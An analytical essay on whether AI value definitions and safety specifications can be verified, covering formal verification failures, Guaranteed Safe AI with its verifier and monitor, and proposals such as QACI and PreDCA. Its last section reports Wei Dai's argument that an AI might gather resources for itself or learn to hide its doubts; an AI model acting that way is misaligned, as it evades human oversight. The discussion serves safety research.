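A definition of values tested on twenty simulated agents may still be wrong about the twenty-first. In formal verification, programmers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. A second program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a compiler and several distributed databases this way, and other researchers have then searched these systems for remaining errors.

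### A perfect proof about a useless program

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and she specifies that, for every input list, no number in the output is larger than the one after it. Insertion sort meets this specification. It starts with an empty list, which is trivially in order, and adds the numbers one at a time, placing each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. Each insertion keeps the list in order, so it is in order after any number of insertions. This short proof by induction covers infinitely many input lists.

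A routine that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list contains no number that is larger than the next. The proof takes one line, and any sound proof checker would accept it. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Suppose she adds that every number in the input must appear in the output and vice versa. A routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, so she needs a third version that says how often each number should appear.

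It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a passing example of a sorting algorithm, which people accept because they can prove that "the resulting list is ordered". A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that specification, though Agarwal's argument doesn't depend on the example.

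Anyone who runs the routine once on 3, 1, 2 and gets nothing back will know that something is wrong, but checking the proof more carefully will never reveal the omission.

### Where the bugs were in verified software

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what all other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. They stated what they took for granted: that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, the kernel can misbehave without contradicting the theorem. (A later proof about the compiled machine code removed the compiler from the list for some processors.) The assumption about hardware is not a formality. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note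 that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they ran on.

The assumption about compilers was also risky. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was faulty. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid programs without warning. One version of the compiler GCC turned a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into one that returns "true". Yang and colleagues pointed out that an incorrect compiler could undermine the work on seL4.

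They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. It also produced wrong code, but the faults were in parts that the proof did not cover. In the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, they had found bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert after about six years of processor time. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes this result from their paper.

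In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues counted bugs by layer in three research prototypes, each of which keeps copies of the same data on several servers.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
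| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program was correct |
| Specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors.

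Specifications were involved in more than two of the sixteen bugs if we count the assumptions they include about a program's surroundings. All eleven bugs in the connecting layer arose because that layer didn't behave as the verified code assumed. One system, Chapar, had a correct proof for algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose client A stores "NA" in a record and then replaces it with "Request", and client B reads the request and stores "Reply" elsewhere. If the network then delivers A's first message again, the server applies it again, and client C can read the reply but find "NA" where the request should be.

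Fonseca and colleagues found sixteen bugs in three systems, which is a small sample. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere. The bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines at the boundary of the verified code, where ordinary testing could find them, and the researchers' testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16.

For a definition of values, the boundary is where brain data and a world model enter the program. A proof about Ku's procedures would assume these inputs are accurate, much as the proof about Chapar assumed a reliable network.

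### Seventeen million lines and one statement

A theorem of pure mathematics does not depend on a network or disk, so more of the risk of error lies in its statement. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

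Nobody could read all that, but certifying the proof didn't require it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after checking whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether the proof is valid. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed these four questions nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean.

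Mathematicians can use software to answer all but the first of these questions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Using several checkers matters because Lean's own checker once had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

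People needed to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on, and experts had already vetted both. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, so he could not have worded it to suit the proof.

Even a short statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's last theorem in two lines of Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is much longer and depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had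 not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the exceptional groups were correct. He thought that by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

That is good evidence against some errors but no evidence against others. If a slip makes a theorem false, as in the Fermat example, every attempt at a proof will fail and somebody will look for the reason. If a slip makes the theorem weaker, as in the sorting example, the proof becomes easier. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with small files whose misleading definitions pass every automatic check and can be caught only by reading them. In one file, 1 counts as a prime.

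AI systems now write formal statements as well as proofs, and these do not always match the text they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI, many of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13 percent, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so these are omissions rather than failed translations.

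Counting subtler mismatches takes much longer because somebody has to read each pair closely. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of OpenAI's pairs "diverge in subtle or significant ways", but they give no number. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that although Lean has checked the formal code, people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to the papers.

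### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend formal verification from programs to what an AI does in the world. In their design, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

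Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Ku's and Christiano's definitions are attempts at something like level 7. Most of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, such as a car that avoids collisions or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, need a far less complete specification.

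Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI objected that the proof is the safest part of the design and that the risk lies in the world model and the specification. One of them, Andrew Dickson, noted that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the physical landing. A co-author of the proposal quotes him and replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

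The reply on world models is that a model may be vague as long as it isn't wrong. It could predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, we could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. The co-author admits that such a cautious test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

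Dalrymple and colleagues add that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and we prove that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. We have to estimate ε from observations of the world, because the proof does not help us estimate it.

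They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a harmful AI needs to predict only what matters to one plan that works, while a safety model has to be right about every plan the verifier might approve. The AI's own model may also be a mass of numbers that nobody can audit.

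Finally, they say that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit. That is true. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticize, and a monitor can detect observations that contradict the model and hand control to a simpler backup system, but stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

The main answer to objections about specifications is that they can be modest. One might list states that a power grid must never enter, or require only that the backup system could still restore safety, without describing what people value. Other AI systems could look for situations where a proposed specification permits something that the people who wrote it would reject. The co-author concedes that the approach is unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on individual people's actions, and that it is not meant to give an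 advanced AI good goals.

Some commenters thought even this was too optimistic. One called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. That goes too far if it includes power grids, where engineers largely agree on which states are dangerous. Another commenter asked how anybody could produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. This objection is much harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification might define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome, which is close to Christiano's definition and has the same difficulties.

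By 2026 the most visible progress had been on the verifier. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that many of the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification. Since then, according to Avigad and colleagues, Claude has verified Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines over 11 days. The Lean project's timeline for June 2026 includes a new company, Pramaana Labs, with $27 million for formal verification. Easier proofs could also help people find errors in specifications. A programmer could ask an AI for the simplest routine that provably meets her sorting specification, and it might well return one that always outputs an empty list. She would see at once that she had forgotten to require the output to contain the same items as the input. If she asked instead for the simplest world that scores highest under a definition of values, she would have to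 judge whether that world was good.

### Two impossibility arguments

Two papers argue that perfect specifications or perfect certificates are impossible in principle. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, applies information theory to specifications. Let O be the truth about whether a situation is harmful, and let I be the information in an AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain we are about O, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

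I(O;I) < H(O).

The inequality would hold for anything if it used ≤ instead of <, because nobody can remove more uncertainty than there is. The strict inequality depends on the premise that harm is "external" to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks.

We can test this premise on prime numbers. If we pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, the entropy of whether it is prime is 0.81 bits, because 25 of the 100 numbers are prime. Primality is external to any program in the ordinary sense, because no programmer decides which numbers are prime. Yet a short program can remove all 0.81 bits of uncertainty by looking for divisors. "External" must therefore mean that the specification does not fully determine what is harmful, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

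Young's point about ambiguity is more substantial. A doctor may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, so no single ranking can agree with all of them. But we can't tell from entropy whether one side is mistaken or whether they mean different things by "harm". A specification also doesn't have to be complete to be safe. A rule could forbid every harmful action along with many harmless ones, though some benefits would be lost.

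Agarwal takes as given a mathematical specification of alignment, perhaps one that no program can compute, and asks whether a procedure could certify that an AI meets it. Ideally, the procedure would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

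One part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed memory are not general enough for the theorem to apply. For ordinary neural networks, the problem is only NP-hard, meaning every known method takes exponentially long in the worst cases. The argument depends on the premise that one procedure must judge every possible system. No procedure can correctly judge every possible sorting program either, but we can prove that insertion sort works. A designer can likewise choose to build a system that comes with a proof.

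In Agarwal's testing example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than its threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on through 0.9 cannot distinguish a system with a threshold of 0.04 from one with a threshold of 0.06. But a single test at 0.05 can, and it correctly classifies every other system except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. The general proof avoids this problem by letting an adversary choose the boundary after the tests.

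Agarwal's proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only from finitely many outputs. A verifier that could read the program would see the threshold without running any tests. The proof about insertion sort covers infinitely many lists because it uses the code. Agarwal's assumption is still realistic for large neural networks, because hardly anyone can interpret their weights even with full access to them. For these systems, the result is a fair warning about the limits of testing.

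Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network that should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain region. A fast, sound method certified at most 49 percent of the region. For the whole region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. But the network was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in parts of the region, and a sound method cannot certify it there. A slower method might be able to determine whether the property holds for such a small network.

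### Primes and values

Neither argument rules out proving things about a definition like Ku's, and neither does the fact that nobody can compute it. Mathematicians try to prove the Riemann hypothesis even though it is about infinitely many zeros, which nobody could check one by one. Someone might likewise prove, without running Ku's program, that it returns everyone's shared ranking if they all agree. Someone might also try to prove that distinguishing white from yellow lines in a car park can't change the outcome if no one cares about the colour. With the voting rule in the earlier example, that attempt would fail and reveal a fault. Fonseca and colleagues recommend proving properties of specifications for this reason.

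Such theorems can rule out bad definitions, but they can't show that we have the right one. The Lean website defines a prime in one line as a number greater than 1 that is not divisible by any number between 1 and itself. A reader can confirm that this definition includes 2, 3 and 5 and excludes 1, 4 and 9. A colleague who prefers to define a prime as a number with exactly two divisors can prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Mathematicians once disagreed about whether 1 is prime, but they settled it by convention and reworded a few theorems.

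If an AI proved that Ku's program and QACI recommend different actions for the same town, at least one of the definitions would have to be wrong. Mathematicians can test a definition of "prime" against agreed cases like 2, 3 and 5, but the residents have no such cases to show which definition is wrong. They also cannot choose a definition by convention, as mathematicians did when they decided that 1 is not prime, because the AI would act on whichever definition they chose.

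## What would count as progress or refutation

Two people who prefer different definitions of value, and have no agreed cases to decide between them, can still compare what each definition leaves unexplained, what anyone can prove about it, and how its author responds when a reader finds a fault. They might first ask whether an exact definition is worth having if nobody can evaluate it. The usual argument for having one comes from chess.

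### Chess on an imaginary computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. But one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. Each step in algebra follows necessarily from the one before, but a chess player can answer a move in many ways, so Poe thought gears could not determine the reply.

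The answer to Poe is a search through every line of play to its end, which Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described and immediately called impractical. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each player, there are some 10^120 lines. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10^90 years for its first move. (His own figures give about 10^106.)

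*Unbounded analysis* uses this history to defend solving a problem for an unlimited computer first. If we can't write a program that would solve it even with unlimited time and memory, we can't write one for a real machine, because that program would also run on the unlimited one. Poe could not have started on a practical chess program because he had no idea what such a program would do. Shannon did know, but another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

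The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose its research problems this way. One example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. A version of AIXI could solve this by brute force if an indestructible box scored the computer's actions, but no such box exists for diamond. The computer has to look inside its own theories for carbon atoms bonded to four others, and it has to keep finding them when a better theory describes protons and electrons instead. MIRI did not know how to program this even with unlimited computing power. A definition of values is an attempt to write the scoring rule that such a box would use.

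A known weakness of the method is that the problem for an unlimited computer may differ from the practical one. Shannon said his problem was to produce skilful play, rather than perfect or merely legal play. A perfect player needs to know only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. If two moves both lead to a draw with best play, it has no reason to prefer the one that sets a human opponent a harder problem. Shannon's practical formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. The formula roughly approximates the perfect values, but it also reflects how easy a position is to win.

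Practical chess programs combine the values of positions the same way the perfect player does, but they look only a few moves ahead. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the first. Programmers could test a shortcut by playing games with it. Nobody knows which parts of Ku's program or QACI a similar shortcut could keep, and there is nothing like a game result to learn from.

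*Unbounded analysis* admits that someone can also make a problem easy by removing the difficult part. Suppose we want to know how an AI could trust a successor it designs. If we assume the AI can simulate the successor exactly, the problem disappears, but the AI must then be larger than the successor, so we learn nothing about how it could trust a more capable one. Ku's assumption of a complete causal model of the world has a similar effect on the diamond problem, because whoever supplies the model has already decided which objects it contains.

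### Replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful in further theorizing and, after that, as simple as possible. Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists accepted a concept less similar to it because the new one was more useful.

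Carnap's work on scientific confirmation shows what a fruitful replacement can do. Suppose an experiment raises the probability of a theory from 1 percent to 10 percent. The result confirms the theory in the sense of making it more probable than before, but not in the sense of making it probable. Carnap gave each sense its own formula:

P(H | E) > P(H) and P(H | E) > t,

where H is the theory, E is the evidence and t is some high threshold. This removed a paradox. Several plausible principles about confirmation had together implied that every statement confirms every other, but some of the principles hold only for one sense and some only for the other.

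"What a person values" may be ambiguous too. Kosoy's formula defines it as a goal that the person's actions serve unusually well, Ku's program as what she would value after reasoning by her own standards, and QACI as what she would write down if given a week. Carnap allowed several explications of a term for different purposes and saw no need to call one correct. That works for biologists and cooks who use "fish" differently, but an AI with a single goal can follow only one definition, or one way of combining them.

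Christiano's definition is the simplest of the four proposals, since it needs little more than a model of a brain and a computer. Ku's has the most detail written out in code. Kosoy's has been the most fruitful, because her framework has given other researchers theorems to prove. Nobody can say much about similarity, because nobody knows what the definitions return for real people.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and vanish when stated exactly. He may well have been right about confirmation. But Strawson's objection matters in practice for an AI's goal, because if the designers' exact concept of harm leaves out something that people mind, people will still mind it.

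### Repairs that predict something

Every proposal has needed repairs, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. He judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, scientists may keep a programme's central claims after a failed prediction and revise its other assumptions. The programme is progressive if the revisions predict something new and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain failures that have already happened. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos makes the discovery of new facts a condition for accepting a theory.

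His favourite example of success was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict where and when a comet would return, which it did 72 years later. His favourite example of failure was Marxism. Its supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized country, and they explained afterwards why it happened in Russia.

PreDCA's formula wrongly assigns a preference for cold to the corridor robot with the reversed map. Restricting the formula to agents whose beliefs are mostly true removes the failure but adds no predictions. A defender could instead change the formula to account for what the robot would do with a corrected map. The new version predicts that the robot will start turning towards the heaters if someone corrects its map, and that other simulated agents with false beliefs will change course similarly when corrected. A tester can check this on agents that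 weren't used to revise the formula.

Ku proposed having the program rank gambles as a repair, but the change could be more than that, because the program would then have to recover people's attitudes to risk. Someone could test whether it does on simulated agents whose attitudes are already known. Until then, there is no basis for calling the revision a success or an excuse. QACI's signatures and slow hash function block attacks that Leake and Persson had thought of. The formal test they hoped for would have been a larger advance, since it might also have covered attacks they hadn't thought of.

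Research on AIXI comes closer to Lakatos's model. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano invented reflective oracles so that agents could predict one another. Ten years later, other researchers used the oracles for a different purpose, to show that such agents can cooperate with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Lakatos also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so his standard sets no deadline for abandoning one.

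### Four kinds of refutation

Four kinds of finding would count heavily against a definition. The table gives the position of each proposal.

| Finding | Christiano's 2012 definition | MetaEthical.AI | QACI | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong on an agreed case | nobody has evaluated it | nobody has evaluated it | nobody has evaluated it | yes, for a toy robot with a false map |
| Result depends on an arbitrary choice | probably: whose brain, and for how long | yes, in invented examples | possible, through its weights | yes, in invented examples |
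| No unique result | only if the person never finishes | yes, for gambles in the 2019 version | yes, at the final step | yes, since part of it is only an outline |
| An ingredient as hard as the whole | disputed | in part: whose brains to include | no, but one is very hard | unclear: recognizing humans |

An agreed case can be obvious. If a definition implied that an ordinary, healthy child values being burned, we could reject it without a theory of ethics. Working out what a definition implies is the hard part, and only PreDCA's formula is simple enough to apply by hand to a small agent.

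Lakatos's work on mathematics suggests how to treat such a counterexample. For a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and mathematicians once conjectured that every solid with flat faces gives 2. A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Restricting the theorem to solids without holes is reasonable because a particular step in the proof also fails for the frame, which shows why holes matter. Kosoy could similarly restrict PreDCA to agents with mostly true beliefs, because the formula relies on a connection between results and aims that false beliefs break. But this restriction might exclude some of the AI's users.

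A definition's dependence on a choice is a fault if its supporters accept two settings as equally reasonable and those settings lead to opposite actions where the difference is important. Otherwise it may be harmless, like a temperature's dependence on the choice of scale. Leike and Hutter proved something similar to the first case about AIXI's choice of machine. The examples in which Ku's weights change the result use invented numbers. A stronger case would need a simulated agent complicated enough to have several plausible interpretations but small enough for someone to calculate the scores.

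A missing or ambiguous result is the easiest of the four to find, because finding it doesn't require evaluating anything. *Unbounded analysis* describes a programmer who writes the parts of a chess program that display the board and read the moves, uses random numbers for the "ideal goodness" of each move, and then discovers that she can't write the code for that goodness. She could have learned this at a whiteboard. A reader found the gap in Ku's program just by asking about gambles. Such gaps show that a definition is unfinished, and its author can often fill them without giving up the main idea.

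The fourth finding is what *Unbounded analysis* calls a residual term. Suppose an author has a formula for an agent that cannot damage itself, and wants to extend it to an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head. She adds a symbol for the expected utility of everything the agent does to its own hardware. The formula now looks complete, but she hasn't said how to calculate the symbol's value, which is the whole difficulty.

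One test for this is whether someone could supply the ingredient without first answering the original question. Christiano's brain recordings pass this test, even if his simulated person still faces the original problem. QACI's goal-directed AI passes too, although nobody knows how to build one. Recognizing humans is surely easier than discovering what they value, unless the AI must also detect every attacker that imitates a human. Choosing whose brains to put into Ku's program requires an ethical judgement, but a much smaller one than the program is supposed to make.

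### Three kinds of progress

A later definition is better than an earlier one if its assumptions are fewer or easier to satisfy. Ku made this kind of progress by defining the step that Yudkowsky had called "something complicated". Whether QACI improves on Christiano's definition is harder to judge. QACI does not need recordings of a brain or an infinite computer for the person to use, but it adds a list of functions that Leake and Persson describe without fully constructing. Christiano moved to a definition that would be easier for the AI to reason about, but it needs honest answers from an AI, which are not yet available.

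One commenter on Orthogonal's plans wanted to see QACI applied separately to easier problems, such as maximizing diamond. This would be a good test because people who disagree about ethics can still agree on how much diamond there is, so a failure would be obvious. Orthogonal does not appear to have published such an application.

A theorem about a definition's result would also be progress, and Shannon's paper contains a small model for one, with a proof that doesn't require evaluating any line of play. Suppose the rules of chess let a player pass instead of moving. Then White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of White's position. White had no winning move, so Black has none either.

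Nobody seems to have proved a comparable theorem about the complete definitions of Christiano, Ku or Orthogonal, not even that they always return a preference that everyone shares. Kosoy's conjecture about compatible beliefs is the closest attempt. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, so exact statements worth proving may be scarcer than proofs.

Independent definitions might also turn out to agree. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave very different definitions of a computable function, one using rules for rewriting formulas and the other an imaginary machine. Turing proved that both pick out the same functions, which helped persuade mathematicians that the concept was natural.

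Nobody appears to have applied two full definitions of value to the same agent. For the two-state brain with a button, Ku's requirements allow two readings and Kosoy's formula selects one of them, so even this tiny case does not establish that they agree. Agreement would also be weaker evidence here than in Turing's case, because the proposals come from people who read one another's work. Several of the proposals also favour whatever a short program can describe, so they could share a mistake.

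### The proposals by late 2026

Ku does not appear to have released a new version of MetaEthical.AI since the 2021 talk. Mitchell Porter, a regular participant in online discussions of AI alignment, called the program the most sophisticated sketch he had seen of how to make an AI friendly to humans. He counted it as one of three milestones, along with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and Christiano's 2016 proposal for amplifying an AI's abilities while keeping it aligned. Porter thought it conceivable that Ku's scheme could be enough to solve the problem. He granted that it is an idealization, but thought "surely a bounded version that uses heuristic models can be realized".

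The word "surely" needs an argument. Shannon's successors took decades to get from a specification of perfect chess to a program that played well, even though they could see which programs won. Approximations to Ku's program have no comparable test, and a heuristic that almost always finds the right reading of a brain might fail on exactly the people for whom competing readings are close. Porter's judgement that the sketch is unusually complete is easier to accept, because few other people have written down every stage from a brain to a goal.

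When Leake announced Orthogonal, the organization expected significant progress within "months to years". The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names Leake and Persson as working on QACI and lists one result for the year, a post about priors that attackers might not be able to exploit. It records $55,000 in announced funding and found no published critiques. For a plan this ambitious, the lack of critiques probably means few outsiders had studied it closely.

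In a LessWrong post under the name carado, Leake calls malignancy in the prior a "strong crux" of designing goals. Malignancy here is the danger that hypotheses containing hostile agents, such as the forger's simulation in the 2023 proposal, will distort the AI's conclusions. In March 2026 Orthogonal's donation page still described QACI as its foremost agenda, though a page staying online is weak evidence of continuing research.

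Kosoy's programme has been more active. The 2024 review estimates that it had three full-time-equivalent researchers and $123,000 in announced funding. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the same number of researchers and lists Britain's AI Security Institute among the funders. It names six results, including guarantees for decisions under uncertainty and Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Ogren's title refers to the restriction that had kept Kosoy's framework from representing a wish for certain programs not to run. Others have connected the framework to quantum mechanics. By Lakatos's standard this is the healthiest of the programmes, but most of its results concern learning and physics, and they have not yet shown that PreDCA would find the right user or the right values.

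### Relying on one theory of ethics

Porter's confidence in Ku's scheme is the kind that worries Wei Dai, who recently argued that nobody should build a consequential AI on their own solution to metaethics. Programmers have a similar rule about cryptography, which is that nobody should protect anything important with a new cipher until experts have reviewed it extensively and agree that it is secure.

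Dai's reason is that different theories of value call for incompatible designs. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, an AI should find and follow them, and aligning it with human values would be the wrong goal. If there are no such truths, an AI built to follow them could be disastrous. Theories also disagree about whether people can be wrong about their values, and if they can, they may badly need help thinking about them. Dai suspects that many researchers assume one of these views without noticing.

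When asked what a designer could do instead, Dai suggested finding schemes that don't depend on disputed philosophy and explaining why the outcome would be at least acceptable under each plausible theory. None of the proposals clearly passes this test. PreDCA uses the values a person had before the AI existed, so it would preserve any mistakes in them, which is a problem if she could have been wrong about her values. Christiano's simulated person might discover independent moral truths, but if her original values needed no correction, a million years of reflection could only make them worse. Ku's program would follow independent moral truths only if people's own standards told them to look for such truths and their simulated selves found them.

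Dai also suggested working out how philosophical reasoning succeeds, telling company leaders and the public if the problem looks too hard, and supporting a pause in AI development. A reader found it odd to warn against home-made metaethics and then recommend a theory of philosophical reasoning, which is no more settled. Dai replied that philosophers have already put far more effort into metaethics, so a solution everyone would accept is less likely to be found there, but did not think the chances were high in either area.

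Another reader pointed out that academic metaethics is mostly about what values are, and often offers little help in discovering the right ones. Dai accepted that the warning applies to both questions, so it covers Christiano's trust in long reflection as well as Ku's explicit theory. The comparison with ciphers is limited, because cryptographers can settle an argument by breaking the cipher, while even experts may continue to disagree about whether a theory of value is flawed.

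Dai applies the same doubt to the AI in a related argument. Anyone who reasons well about ethics today should be uncertain what values are, so an AI that reasons well should be uncertain whether it ought to serve human wishes. It might then gather resources for itself until it had settled the question. Training the AI to be sure of its loyalty could damage its reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. One respondent suggested dividing the work, so that one system studies philosophy without acting on its conclusions, another plans on people's behalf, and others just follow instructions, but was not sure that this would remove the conflict.

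Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can change what it wants. A designer could try to prevent this by giving the AI a fixed formula such as QACI as its goal. The AI's doubts about ethics could then change only its predictions of what the formula returns, so they would give it no reason to abandon the people the formula was meant to serve. But they would also give it no reason to correct the formula if it found that Leake and Persson had made a mistake.
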